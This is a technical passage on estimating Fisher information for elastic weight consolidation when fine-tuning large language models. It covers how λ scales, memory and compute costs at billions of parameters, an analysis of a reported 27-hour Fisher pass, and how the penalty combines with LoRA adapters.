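In a language model the label is the next token, and a text supplies one at every position. The exact Fisher would require a separate gradient for every entry in the vocabulary at every position. Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so a single text of 1,000 tokens would take about 150 million backward passes (the calculations that turn a loss into gradients). Nobody computes this for a real language model. Even one example takes too much computation, so using fewer examples, as van de Ven suggests, does not help.

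That leaves sampled and data labels. It also raises the question of what counts as one example. The token-level Fisher treats every position as an example. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) takes the contexts from a body of text and draws each next token t from the model, a definition that in the notation used here reads

F_i = E_context E_t [ (∂_i log p(t | context))² ],

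where ∂_i is the derivative with respect to weight i. The sequence-level Fisher treats a whole text as a single output. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, define it for a complete response y that the model writes to a prompt x:

F_i = E_x E_y [ (∂_i log p(y | x))² ].

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) likewise counts a whole string as one sample, on the grounds that a language model is a model of sequences.

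Zhang and colleagues also show that the token-level value at a given position equals the probability-weighted variance, across the possible next tokens, of the weight's effect on their logits. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" equally barely affects the choice between them, so its value is low. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average value was about a sixth of what it would have been if every token in the vocabulary had been equally likely, because most weights affect the plausible next tokens in much the same way.

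### Why the cross terms vanish

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is a sum as well. Let s_t be the part of weight i's gradient that comes from position t. Squaring the whole gradient gives

(s_1 + … + s_T)² = Σ s_t² + 2 Σ_{u<t} s_u s_t.

The token-level Fisher needs only the first sum. The second consists of cross terms between tokens, and Zhang and colleagues prove that these average to zero if the model wrote the text:

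1. Hold the text before position t fixed. The average of s_t over the model's predictions for the next token is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1.
2. The earlier gradient s_u is already settled at that point, so the average of s_u × s_t is s_u times zero.
3. Since this is true for every possible beginning, it is true of the overall average.

The sequence-level Fisher is therefore the sum of the token-level values along each of the model's own responses, averaged over those responses. The proof requires the responses to be sampled from the model's actual probabilities. Zhang and colleagues generated text at temperature 1 and did not exclude unlikely tokens. Many chat services use a lower temperature to make text more predictable, and the first step of the proof would not hold for text generated that way.

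The program can also use existing text. It feeds a document to the model, draws a substitute token from the prediction at each position, and computes the loss on the substitutes while keeping the original document as the context. Once the document is fixed, the draws are independent and each gradient averages to zero, so the cross terms again disappear. This method avoids slow token-by-token generation. In tests on language tasks, Wiest included a baseline that draws one token for each position of the answer.

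Cross terms between separate examples vanish for the same reason. Let c_i be the gradient of the average loss over a batch of B examples. In general,

average of B × c_i² = average of g_i² + (B − 1) × (average of g_i)².

When the labels are drawn from the model, the expected value of g_i is zero, so the last term drops out. Squaring the average gradient of a batch and multiplying by B then gives the right answer in expectation. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives this estimator and notes its convenience. *Sophia* (2023) uses it in an optimizer for pretraining language models because ordinary software provides only a batch's average gradient. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) approximates the same formula with less computation.

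Squaring a summed gradient gives a noisier estimate than averaging separate squares. If the gradients follow a bell curve, one squared sum has a standard deviation of about 140% of the true value, however many examples went into it. Averaging 128 separate squares would reduce that to about 12%. Precision depends on the number of squares, so 1,000 batches give roughly the precision of 1,000 single examples. Summing over examples is worthwhile mainly when a single example would leave the hardware idle, or when a few examples have far larger gradients than the rest. Summing over the tokens of a text is much more worthwhile, because separate squares would need a backward pass for each token.

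Data labels offer no such guarantee. Take ten cases in which the two-token model gives the first token a probability of 0.9:

- If the first token is correct all ten times, the gradients add up to 1, and the square of the sum is 1. The separate squares add up to only 0.1.
- If it is correct nine times out of ten, the gradients cancel and the square of the sum is 0. The separate squares add up to 0.9.

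Squaring the sum can thus give a value that is ten times too large, or zero. For examples drawn at random, the formula above shows that the error depends on the average gradient. At the end of training, that average is close to zero on the training data, which may explain why batching did so little harm in van de Ven's experiments. The error can be larger for a downloaded model tested on substitute text, because the model was not trained to a minimum on that text.

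Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, draw the same distinction, that estimates from batches are unbiased with sampled labels and biased with data labels. They note that people who need each example's squared gradient often use a batch size of one, which loses much of the speed of parallel hardware. The empirical Fisher, unlike the sampled Fisher, therefore requires either a batch size of one or software that returns each example's gradient.

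Even with a batch size of one document, the gradient is a sum over all token positions, so squaring it gives a sequence-level empirical value that includes cross terms between tokens. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), which uses gradients to measure a model's uncertainty, points out that treating tokens separately requires a number of backward passes proportional to the length of the text. Programs that compute the empirical Fisher one document at a time avoid cross terms between documents but keep those between tokens in the same document.

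### Which text should stand for the old knowledge?

The average over inputs also requires text. Someone with a downloaded model can use a sample of data similar to the pretraining data, a benchmark, or text the model generates.

A pretraining sample gives the broadest protection, and it can be small. In *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020) continued training RoBERTa, an early language model that fills in missing words, on biomedical articles. They estimated the Fisher from generic text such as books, Wikipedia and web pages. They also compared four ways of choosing just 0.1% of that text, about 42,000 segments: at random, by largest gradients, by smallest gradients, or evenly across gradient sizes. The average score on general language tasks was between 87.3 and 87.6 with all four methods, compared with 84.0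 without EWC and 88.0 before the biomedical training.

*Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* (2024) also found that the amount of text matters little. It compared Fisher values for BERT, another early language model, from a full collection of Wikipedia articles with values from a fraction of it. Between 1% and 5% of the collection was enough to get reliable values for the most important weights. In both studies, the smaller sample came from the same kind of text as the larger one, so the results show that sampling error is manageable but not how much a different kind of text would change the ranking of the weights.

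A benchmark such as MMLU, which Šliogeris and colleagues used, is easier to obtain but much narrower. A weight that matters only for writing code or conversing in Spanish might have a Fisher value near zero on the benchmark's questions and so go unprotected. Using the same benchmark later to test for forgetting may also overstate how much the model has kept elsewhere, because it tests the abilities that were protected most.

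The Fisher can be estimated from a model's own output, even when a company has published nothing about its training data. Zhang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using one response to each of 800 mathematics problems. Because the tokens in these responses are already samples from the model's predictions, ordinary code for the empirical Fisher computes the sampled Fisher, and using batches doesn't bias the estimate. This approach protects the behaviour that the prompts bring out, but gives little protection to knowledge that seldom appears in the responses. For example, responses to 800 mathematics problems would provide little information about which weights the model's French depends on.

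Because F is an average, the Fisher for a mixture of texts is the weighted average of the Fishers for its parts. A user who cares equally about code and conversation can estimate the Fisher separately for each and add the two, as long as both use the same scale.

### Why λ can be 1 in one study and 10 million in another

Multiplying the loss by a constant c multiplies every gradient by c and every Fisher value by c². The best λ then falls by a factor of c², and nothing else changes. Several routine programming choices have this kind of effect:

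| Choice when computing F | Effect on F | λ needed for the same penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average the loss over a batch of 128, then square (sampled labels) | 128 times smaller | 128 times larger |
| Average the loss over a text's 1,000 tokens instead of adding it up | 1 million times smaller | 1 million times larger |
| Add up F over 10,000 examples instead of averaging | 10,000 times larger | 10,000 times smaller |
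| Leave in a loss multiplier of 65,536, common in 16-bit training | 4.3 billion times larger | 4.3 billion times smaller |

The first row probably explains the shift in λ on Split MNIST. van de Ven's formula for the batched version sums the gradients, which would make F larger and the best λ smaller. But the best λ was larger, which would be expected if the code averaged the loss over each batch. The best λ also depends on the scale of the new task's loss. Some papers leave out the factor of ½ in front of the penalty, which halves the best λ.

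The published values vary accordingly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose 400. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tried values from 12 to 175 for its reinforcement-learning agents and found that 25 worked best. Arumae and colleagues tried only values from 0.5 to 10. With values above 1, EWC stopped almost all forgetting, but RoBERTa learned biomedical text poorly.

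In *Mitigating the Diminishing Effect of Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2022), Kruengkrai and Yamagishi trained BERT first on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and then on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. The useful range for EWC's penalty weight λ was 100,000 to 10 million, and values from 1 to 10,000 had no effect on forgetting. They traced the problem to the Fisher values, which they had estimated from data labels after training had converged. Of the nonzero values, 85.9% were below 10⁻¹⁰.

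RoBERTa and BERT are similar models, and both papers write F as an average of squared gradients, so the contrast must come largely from scale. Arumae and colleagues report that the squared gradients of a text segment, summed over all the weights, averaged about 10 million. That is about 0.08 per weight for RoBERTa's base version, which has roughly 125 million weights. A few large values dominate such an average, so it is not directly comparable with BERT's 10⁻¹⁰, but the gap is easily large enough to explain the difference in λ.

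Kruengkrai and Yamagishi proposed two penalties that work with smaller numbers. One takes the square root of the whole sum:

λ √( Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)² + ε ),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the derivative finite at the anchor. The other replaces squares with absolute values:

λ Σ G_i |θ_i − θ*_i|,

where G_i is the average absolute gradient.

| Training on MNLI, then FEVER | λ | MNLI accuracy | FEVER accuracy |
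|---|---|---|---|
| Before FEVER | – | 83.9% | 67.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 74.9% | 88.2% |
| EWC | 10,000,000 | 79.3% | 86.3% |
| Square-root version | 1,000 | 78.7% | 86.8% |
| Absolute-value version | 1 | 78.7% | 87.2% |
| EWC with F removed | 0.01 | 75.9% | 88.0% |

Once λ is large enough, ordinary EWC preserves as much accuracy on the old task as the new penalties do, recovering about half of what was lost. The fading therefore came from the scale of the Fisher values rather than a flaw in the method. In the last row, a uniform penalty recovered only one point, which shows that the tiny Fisher values still carried useful information. The benefit was smaller in other sequences of datasets. When the second dataset was VitaminC, a harder fact-checking set, EWC raised accuracy on MNLI by only half a point.

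Both alternatives change the penalty's behavior as well as its units. The square-root version pulls the weights in the same direction as EWC, but the effective strength of the pull falls as the weights drift further away. It also halves the number of orders of magnitude by which λ can vary, since multiplying F by 10,000 multiplies the penalty by only 100. The absolute-value version changes the relative protection of the weights. If one weight's gradients are ten times another's, EWC protects it 100 times as strongly, while the absolute-value version protects it only ten times as strongly. Its pull also stays constant with distance instead of growing like a spring's.

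The best λ for ordinary EWC still ranged from 100,000 to 10 million across their datasets, even though the code was the same throughout. Dividing F by its average before training would remove every constant factor in the first table and make values of λ easier to compare between papers, but researchers would still need to search for the best value.

Very small Fisher values can also round to zero when they are stored. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so most of BERT's Fisher values would become zero if stored that way. Those weights would then have no protection, whatever the value of λ. Multiplying F by a large constant before storing it avoids the problem, as does using bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range but lower precision.

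## How much time and storage does the Fisher estimate need at billions of parameters?

EWC adds to the time and memory needed for fine-tuning in three ways. Before the new training starts, a one-off calculation, called the Fisher pass here, runs the old model over some text and averages the squared gradients. The importance values F and the anchor weights θ* then take up memory until training ends, and every training step has to include the penalty. The time for the Fisher pass depends largely on how much text it covers, while the storage depends only on the number of weights, so a change that reduces one may not reduce the other.

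### Storing F and the anchors

The full Fisher matrix for a model with 7 billion weights is too large to store, at about 2 × 10²⁰ bytes in 32-bit numbers. The diagonal takes 28 GB for the same model and 280 GB for one with 70 billion weights, or half that in 16-bit numbers.

The anchors, which are the weights' values before training, take less room. Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format, so a 16-bit copy is exact. It takes up 14 GB for 7 billion weights and 140 GB for 70 billion. Training changes the weights, so the program needs this copy as well as the current values. Anyone who has downloaded the model already has the copy on disk.

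In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on records of activity in a simulated household. They combined EWC with LoRA partly because ordinary EWC stores a frozen copy of the model and an equally large set of Fisher values alongside the model being trained, which they said "triples the memory usage". They therefore left ordinary EWC out of their tests on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights.

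Their count is right for the weights alone, but full fine-tuning with Adam already takes 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and running averages. A 32-bit F and 16-bit anchors add 6 bytes per weight, or 38%. Storing F in 16 bits as well lowers the increase to 25%. For a 2-billion-weight model like the one Šliogeris and colleagues trained in full, the penalty with a 32-bit F would raise memory from about 32 GB to 44 GB.

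The table below compares the main jobs. It leaves out activations, the intermediate results kept for the backward pass, because their size depends on the length and number of texts.

| Job | Bytes per weight | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning, without the small added matrices | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| Fisher pass, one layer's gradient at a time | 6 | 42 GB | 420 GB |
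| Plain Fisher pass | 8 | 56 GB | 560 GB |
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 16 | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Full fine-tuning with Adam and EWC | 22 | 154 GB | 1,540 GB |

EWC adds moderately to the requirements of full fine-tuning, but the addition can still exceed the available hardware. Two machines with eight 80 GB GPUs each have 1,280 GB of GPU memory in total, enough for full fine-tuning of the 70-billion-weight model if the activations are small. With EWC, the same job needs a third machine unless F and the anchors are kept in main memory.

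### Memory during the Fisher pass

The Fisher pass needs no optimizer. For each weight, a plain version holds the weight itself (2 bytes), its gradient (2 bytes) and the running total of its squared gradients (4 bytes). The running total should use 32-bit numbers even if the finished file uses 16-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a total stops growing once it is a few hundred times larger than the squares added to it, so most of a long pass would not change it.

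At 8 bytes per weight, the plain Fisher pass needs half as much memory as full fine-tuning but four times as much as LoRA fine-tuning. People who chose LoRA to save memory are therefore the most likely to run out. A 24 GB GPU can train a 7-billion-weight model with LoRA on short texts, but it cannot hold the 56 GB that the Fisher pass requires.

The program can save memory by processing the gradients one layer at a time. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first, so the program can square each layer's gradient as soon as it is ready, add the squares to the running total and delete the gradient. In a 7-billion-weight model with 32 layers, one layer's gradient takes about 0.4 GB in 16-bit numbers, compared with 14 GB for all of them, so this reduces the memory requirement to about 42 GB. The change takes only a few lines of code in PyTorch, which lets a programmer attach a function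 to each weight matrix that runs when its gradient is complete.

A program can also divide the layers into groups and make a separate pass for each. With four groups, the running total takes 7 GB instead of 28, and the program writes each finished part to disk. The job then needs about 21 GB plus activations, which might just fit on a 24 GB card. It takes longer, though, because every pass repeats much of the calculation.

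For larger models, the usual solution is sharding, which splits the stored numbers across several GPUs. ZeRO, the source of the 16 bytes per weight figure for Adam, works this way. Each GPU keeps a fraction of every layer. When the calculation reaches a layer, the GPUs exchange their fractions so that each briefly has the full layer, then discard the parts they received. With eight GPUs, the layer-by-layer Fisher pass for 70 billion weights takes 52.5 GB on each, so it fits on 80 GB cards with some room for activations.

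Sharding can change the Fisher estimate as well as the memory use. In ordinary sharded training, each GPU works on different texts, and the software adds up their gradients before giving each GPU its share. A program that squares those shares therefore squares a sum over several texts. This is harmless after rescaling if the labels are drawn from the model, but if they come from the data, it brings back the bias of the batched empirical Fisher. To avoid that bias, the program has to square the gradients before the GPUs combine them, or have all the GPUs work on the same text.

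A 7-billion-parameter model doesn't need to be sharded across 80 GB GPUs if the program discards gradients layer by layer. Eight GPUs can each process an eighth of the texts, keep their own running totals of squared gradients, and average them once at the end.

### How long the arithmetic takes

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The forward pass takes two, because the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a sum. The backward pass takes four, two for the gradient of each layer's inputs and two for the gradient of its weights. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares different positions in the text. For GPT-J, with texts of 2,048 tokens, attention adds less than a tenth to the count.

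Nvidia's A100 GPU can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-written program might sustain 40% of that. At this speed, a Fisher pass over texts of 2,048 tokens would take the following amounts of GPU time:

| Number of texts | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 5,000 | 57 minutes | 9.6 hours |
| 20,000 | 3.8 hours | 38 hours |

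Eight GPUs sharing the work evenly would finish the longest of these passes in about five hours. Some programs save memory by recomputing activations during the backward pass, which raises the operation count from six to about eight.

By the same rule, dividing the layers into four groups takes 15 operations per weight per token instead of 6, so the pass takes 2.5 times as long but needs half the memory. The four forward passes take 8 operations. Each backward pass goes down only as far as its group, so the gradients for layer inputs take 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 operations, or 5 in total. The weight gradients still take 2 operations across all four groups.

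### The penalty at each training step

The penalty itself needs very little arithmetic. Computing its gradient, λF_i(θ_i − θ*_i), and adding it to the ordinary gradient takes about four operations per weight. A training step on 32 texts of 2,048 tokens each takes nearly 100,000 times as many, because it needs six operations per weight for each of the 65,536 tokens.

Moving the Fisher values and anchors takes longer than calculating with them. For 7 billion weights, the GPU has to read 28 GB of Fisher values and 14 GB of anchors at every step. An A100 reads its own memory at about 2 terabytes per second, so this takes 21 milliseconds, while the rest of the step takes about 22 seconds of GPU time. If the Fisher values and anchors are in the computer's main memory instead, the link to the GPU may carry only about 25 GB per second, and the transfer takes 1.7 seconds, or 8% of the 22-second step.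 But a step on a single text of 512 tokens takes only about 0.17 seconds, so the same transfer would make it about ten times slower.

A careless implementation of the penalty can use more memory and time than necessary. If the penalty is part of the loss that PyTorch differentiates, PyTorch stores θ − θ* for every weight until the backward pass, which takes another 28 GB in 32-bit numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. Adding the penalty's gradient directly to the ordinary gradient, one weight matrix at a time, gives the same training step without that storage. A program that accumulates gradients over several small batches needs to apply the penalty only once per training step.

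### Why gradients for single examples are slow

The time estimates above assume that the GPU runs at a reasonable speed throughout. This is harder when the labels come from the data, because each example then needs a separate gradient.

For a layer with weight matrix W, the gradient from example n in a batch of B examples is the outer product e_n a_nᵀ. As in the Kronecker-factored approximation, a_n holds the layer's inputs and e_n holds the gradients with respect to its outputs. Training needs only the sum of these products over the batch, which a GPU can compute with a single matrix multiplication without forming each product. Storing the products separately would require B matrices the size of W for each layer. For a whole model with 7 billion weights and a batch of eight, they would take 112 GB in 16-bit numbers.

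In simple networks, entry (i, j) of an example's squared gradient is e_i² a_j², where a is the layer's input and e is the gradient at its output. A program can therefore square a and e first, then sum over examples with one matrix multiplication. BackPACK, an extension to PyTorch, computes such quantities during the backward pass. Li and colleagues say it is faster than a plain loop over examples, but that it adds some overhead, requires code changes and does not support every architecture. For example, it does not support layer normalization, a rescaling step that GPT-J and BERT use in every layer.

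The shortcut also gives the wrong answer for text, because the gradient for one text is a sum over positions,

Σ_t e_t a_tᵀ,

and the square of a sum differs from the sum of the squares. Labels drawn from the model don't solve this problem. Through attention, the loss on one predicted token reaches the layer at many earlier positions, so the terms in the sum are related even when the labels are independent. An exact method has to add up the positions within each text before squaring.

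Running the examples one at a time gives the right answer, but on a small network it can leave nearly all of a GPU's capacity unused. Li and colleagues report that the Fisher calculation took 1,250 seconds in their EWC experiments, where the largest network had 2.1 million weights. On that network, even 600,000 images of digits would require only about 8 trillion operations, which their A6000 GPU could do in less than a second, so most of the time probably went on overhead. For larger models, the calculation took less than 12 minutes in total for BERT-Large on eight tasks, 8.1 hours for eight versions of the language model T5-Large on the same type of GPU, and 14.4 hours for versions of BERT trained on 22 datasets.

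They suspect that such inconveniences discourage people from using methods that rely on the Fisher. They cite mergekit, a widely used library for combining models, which leaves out a Fisher-based merging method because the library does not support methods that need gradients or outside data.

With a large language model, processing one example at a time should be much less wasteful if the examples are long. A text of 2,048 tokens gives each layer 2,048 sets of inputs, enough to keep a GPU busy. Processing that text on a 7-billion-weight model takes about 0.7 seconds at the assumed speed. Reading the gradient and updating the running total moves 70 GB within the GPU's memory, which adds about 35 milliseconds, or 5%. A question of 50 tokens takes about 17 milliseconds of arithmetic, but the update still takes 35. Someone who estimates F from short benchmark questions may therefore spend more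 time updating the total than computing gradients.

People already do this calculation on large models for other purposes. *Gradient Computation for SqueezeLLM*, a program on GitHub, computes squared gradients for LLaMA models to find their most sensitive weights. SqueezeLLM uses this information to compress the models by storing their weights less precisely.

### Testing a report of 27 hours

In *How to Complete Domain Tuning while Keeping General Ability in LLM*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the Fisher pass on two models with billions of weights. They were comparing their own, less computationally demanding importance measure with the EWC-LoRA method of Xiang and colleagues, whose procedure they followed for the Fisher. They used 20,000 random samples from the Pile, a large public text collection, with a batch size of at most 8, and ran the calculation on one A800, Nvidia's version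 of the A100 for the Chinese market, which has the same peak speed.

| | GPT-J-6B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the Fisher pass | 27.17 hours | 25.97 hours |
| Average time per sample | 4.9 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Size of the Fisher file | 22.65 GB | 11.97 GB |

The paper's introduction gives different figures for GPT-J, 22 hours and 23 GB. The 23 GB is evidently 22.65 GB rounded up, but the paper does not explain the shorter time.

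Public data support the storage figures. Hugging Face's model page, *GPT-J 6B*, lists 6,053,381,344 weights, which take 24.2 GB at four bytes each. The Hugging Face user jiannanx shares the Fisher file that Xiang and colleagues used, in *fisher-matrix-6B*, as three parts of 10, 9.98 and 4.33 GB. The total of 24.31 GB equals 22.6 binary gigabytes (of 1.074 billion bytes each), so Song and colleagues must have used the binary unit. NVIDIA's *Model Information* gives 3.21 billion weights for the LLaMA model, which take 11.96 binary gigabytes at four bytes each. Both files are therefore the size a 32-bit diagonal should be, and any waste comes from the choice of 32 bits.

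The times are much harder to explain. GPT-J can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, so if each sample was that long, the pass covered 41 million tokens. Processing them would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 3.3 hours at 40% of the A800's 16-bit peak. Song and colleagues measured a time eight times as long, and the gap would be wider if the samples were shorter. They do not report the sample length or the arithmetic precision. Such omissions are common, as van de Ven complains that papers rarely describe exactly how they computed the Fisher.

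Slower arithmetic could explain GPT-J's time. The A800 peaks at 19.5 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the same pass would take at least 21 hours. The 32-bit file is consistent with this, although a program can calculate in 16 bits and save in 32. Memory limits make 32-bit arithmetic somewhat less likely, because GPT-J's weights, gradients and running total would take up 73 GB, leaving little room on an 80 GB card for the activations of eight full-length texts.

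LLaMA's time does not fit the same explanation. The model has about half as many weights as GPT-J, so with samples of the same length it should have taken about half as long, but it took 96% as long. This suggests that most of the time went on overhead that does not depend on model size, such as preparing data or waiting between operations. A straight line through the two measurements would put that overhead at 4.4 seconds per sample, though two measurements cannot show whether the relationship is linear. Copying gradients to main memory is a common cause of delay, but it is probably not the main cause here because it would also have taken about half as long for LLaMA.

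This is an inference, and there is at least one other possible explanation. The LLaMA model accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so if the program truncated samples only at each model's own limit, LLaMA would have processed more text than GPT-J. At the speed implied by GPT-J's time, an average of about 3,700 tokens per sample, including any padding, would account for the 26 hours. The calculation would then have been slow for both models, but not because of a fixed overhead.

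Song and colleagues' own method takes its importance values from a LoRA training run, which lasted 1.15 hours for GPT-J, including five passes through the data. LoRA training skips the gradients for the frozen weights, so it takes about four operations per weight per token instead of the six needed for the Fisher pass. Five passes over the same text would therefore take 20 operations for every six in the Fisher pass, yet the LoRA run finished in less than a twentieth of the time. Either the LoRA run used far less text, or the Fisher program ran far below the GPU's achievable speed. If both had used the same amount of text and run at the same speed, the Fisher pass would have taken about 21 minutes.

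The 27 hours are therefore a poor guide to how much time EWC requires. Numerical precision, sample length and idle time vary from program to program, and at least one of them must have made a large difference here. The 22.65 GB is a better guide to storage, because any complete 32-bit diagonal saved for GPT-J will be that size.

### Expensive compared with what?

Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J with their EWC-LoRA method in 220 minutes on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. According to the notes in their GitHub repository, *World Model for Language Model*, they trained for five passes over 5,318 examples. They calculated the Fisher values from 20,000 examples in the Pile. A 27-hour Fisher pass would take more than seven times as long as the fine-tuning run, even on a faster GPU. The more efficient 3.3-hour pass would still take nearly as long as the fine-tuning.

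An efficient Fisher pass over 1,000 samples would take about 10 minutes. Small samples worked well in van de Ven's image experiments and for Arumae and colleagues' RoBERTa model, but neither result shows how many samples a model with billions of weights needs. If 1,000 are enough, the Fisher pass adds little time even to a short LoRA run.

A Fisher pass also takes little computation compared with longer training. A pass over 20,000 full-length texts would take about a fifth as much arithmetic as one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' runs on 200 million tokens, and a pass over 1,000 texts about 1% as much. GPT-J was pretrained on 402 billion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *gpt j 6B ptmap*, a copy of the model's information page. That is nearly 10,000 times as many tokens as 20,000 full-length texts contain. Pretraining would take about 32,500 hours on an efficient A800, so even the 27-hour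 Fisher pass is less than 0.1% of that time.

Training a model on many tasks in sequence requires a new Fisher pass after each task, because each one adds behaviour that F does not yet cover. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) criticizes Xiang and colleagues and Šliogeris and colleagues for computing Fisher values in advance and keeping them fixed, which it calls impractical for continual learning. This objection does not apply to a single round of fine-tuning. In a long sequence of short LoRA runs, however, the Fisher passes could take up much of the total time.

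Sharing Fisher values can also save time. They are the same for everyone who downloads the same model and wants to protect the same behaviour, so one person can compute them and publish the file for others to download, as jiannanx did for GPT-J. But neither sharing nor a smaller sample reduces the storage F needs. A complete 32-bit diagonal for a 7-billion-weight model still takes 28 GB, twice as much as the frozen 16-bit weights in a LoRA run.

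## How is the penalty combined with low-rank adapters?

A model with LoRA computes with W = W* + BA, where W* holds the frozen original weights. The distance that a weight has moved from its anchor is therefore one entry of the product BA. Xiang and colleagues call that entry h_i and write the EWC penalty, without the usual factor of ½, as

λ Σ F_i h_i².

They named this method EWC-LoRA. Yaoyue Zheng and colleagues later gave the same name to a different method in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*.

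The Fisher estimate F has an entry for every entry of the weight matrix W, but LoRA trains far fewer numbers, which limits how selectively the penalty can act. With a rank of 1, B is a single column and A a single row, and entry (i, j) of the update BA is b_i × a_j. To keep that entry near zero, training has to shrink either b_i, which also shrinks the rest of row i, or a_j, which also shrinks the rest of column j. Protecting one important weight can therefore restrict changes to unimportant weights in the same row or column. With a higher rank, the entries of the update depend less on one another.

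### What LoRA saves

Under LoRA, the frozen weights already in the model serve as the anchors, so EWC needs no separate copy. Adam keeps running averages only for the adapter matrices B and A. For GPT-J, rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices in each attention layer contain 3.7 million weights. Training them with Adam takes about 59 MB, at 16 bytes per weight.

F is now the largest addition:

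| Training GPT-J (6.05 billion weights) | Memory, without activations |
|---|---|
| All weights, with EWC | 133 GB |
| LoRA alone | 12 GB |
| LoRA with a complete 32-bit F | 36 GB |
| LoRA with F for the query and value matrices only | 16 GB |

The last row is possible because h_i is always zero in a matrix without an adapter, so the penalty never uses F there. GPT-J's query and value matrices contain 940 million weights, about 16% of the model. Xiang and colleagues published the complete F as a 24.3 GB file, which could not fit on their 24 GB graphics card beside the model, even with the model's weights stored in 8 bits. They must have loaded only part of F, reduced its precision or kept some of it in main memory.

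The same restriction explains a storage saving that seemed to come from a different method. In *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, another version of their paper on domain tuning, Song, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that their importance values take up 3.5 GB for GPT-J and 1.3 GB for LLaMA 3.2-3B, or 10% to 15% of the size of the Fisher files. Those are the sizes, in binary gigabytes, of 32-bit values for the query and value matrices alone, so a Fisher file limited to the same matrices would be equally small.

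Elastic weight consolidation with LoRA still needs a Fisher pass that runs the whole model forwards and backwards, but the pass can skip the weight gradients for matrices without adapters. For GPT-J with adapters on the query and value matrices, this cuts the arithmetic by about 28% and the memory, excluding activations, from 48 GB to 18 GB. These savings mostly disappear if every large matrix has an adapter.

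The penalty takes more arithmetic per weight with LoRA than in full fine-tuning, because every step has to multiply B by A and backpropagate through the product. At rank 8 this takes about 50 operations for each entry of an adapted matrix, compared with four per weight in full fine-tuning. A LoRA step on a single text of 512 tokens already takes about 2,000 operations per weight, so the penalty adds at most 2.5%.

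As in full fine-tuning, the program should add the penalty's gradient one matrix at a time. Letting PyTorch compute this gradient automatically would use another 3.8 GB of memory for GPT-J's query and value matrices, or 24 GB for the whole model.

### How much does LoRA retain by itself?

Xiang and colleagues trained their models on four household tasks: writing a plan for a chore, naming an activity from its steps, counting the objects in a place and listing the rooms that an object passed through. To measure forgetting, they computed perplexity on 5,000 test examples from the Pile, the collection on which both GPT-Neo, an older open model with 1.3 billion weights, and GPT-J were pretrained. They compared several ways of training GPT-Neo:

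| GPT-Neo | Before training | EWC on all weights | LoRA | LoRA with KL penalty | EWC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan writing | 21.25 | 48.56 | 51.24 | 45.99 | 49.70 |
| Activity naming | 69.22 | 89.98 | 87.98 | 81.42 | 85.43 |
| Counting | 22.68 | 55.67 | 27.84 | 49.48 | 28.87 |
| Object tracking | 30.80 | 95.96 | 87.28 | 63.59 | 85.91 |
| Perplexity on the Pile | 4.120 | 4.995 | 4.360 | 5.029 | 4.193 |

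Perplexity rose by 0.875 with EWC on all weights, but by 0.240 with LoRA and no penalty. Adding the penalty to LoRA reduced the rise to 0.073. LoRA alone therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between ordinary EWC and EWC-LoRA. The penalty removed 70% of the remaining rise, but lowered performance by one to three points on three of the four tasks.

Ordinary EWC looks poor here partly because it learned more. It more than doubled the counting score, while LoRA and EWC-LoRA barely improved it. A higher λ might have reduced ordinary EWC's perplexity, but Xiang and colleagues give λ only for EWC-LoRA. They also don't report perplexity for plain fine-tuning of all the weights, so the table doesn't show how much forgetting ordinary EWC prevented.

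The KL penalty is a form of output matching, so it should reduce forgetting, yet perplexity was much higher with it than without it. The formula Xiang and colleagues print for the penalty is the negative of the KL divergence, so minimizing it would make the two models' outputs differ more. Their formula for the task loss also lacks a minus sign, so the error may be only in the notation. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence that EWC works better than output matching.

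For GPT-J, they compared only LoRA and EWC-LoRA:

| GPT-J | Before training | LoRA | EWC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan writing | 34.31 | 51.23 | 51.23 |
| Activity naming | 87.98 | 90.16 | 88.52 |
| Counting | 30.41 | 63.92 | 67.01 |
| Object tracking | 33.86 | 97.22 | 98.67 |
| Perplexity on the Pile | 3.443 | 3.675 | 3.537 |

Here the penalty removed 59% of LoRA's rise in perplexity with no clear loss of learning. The differences on the tasks are small. On counting, for example, the three-point gap is six questions out of 194.

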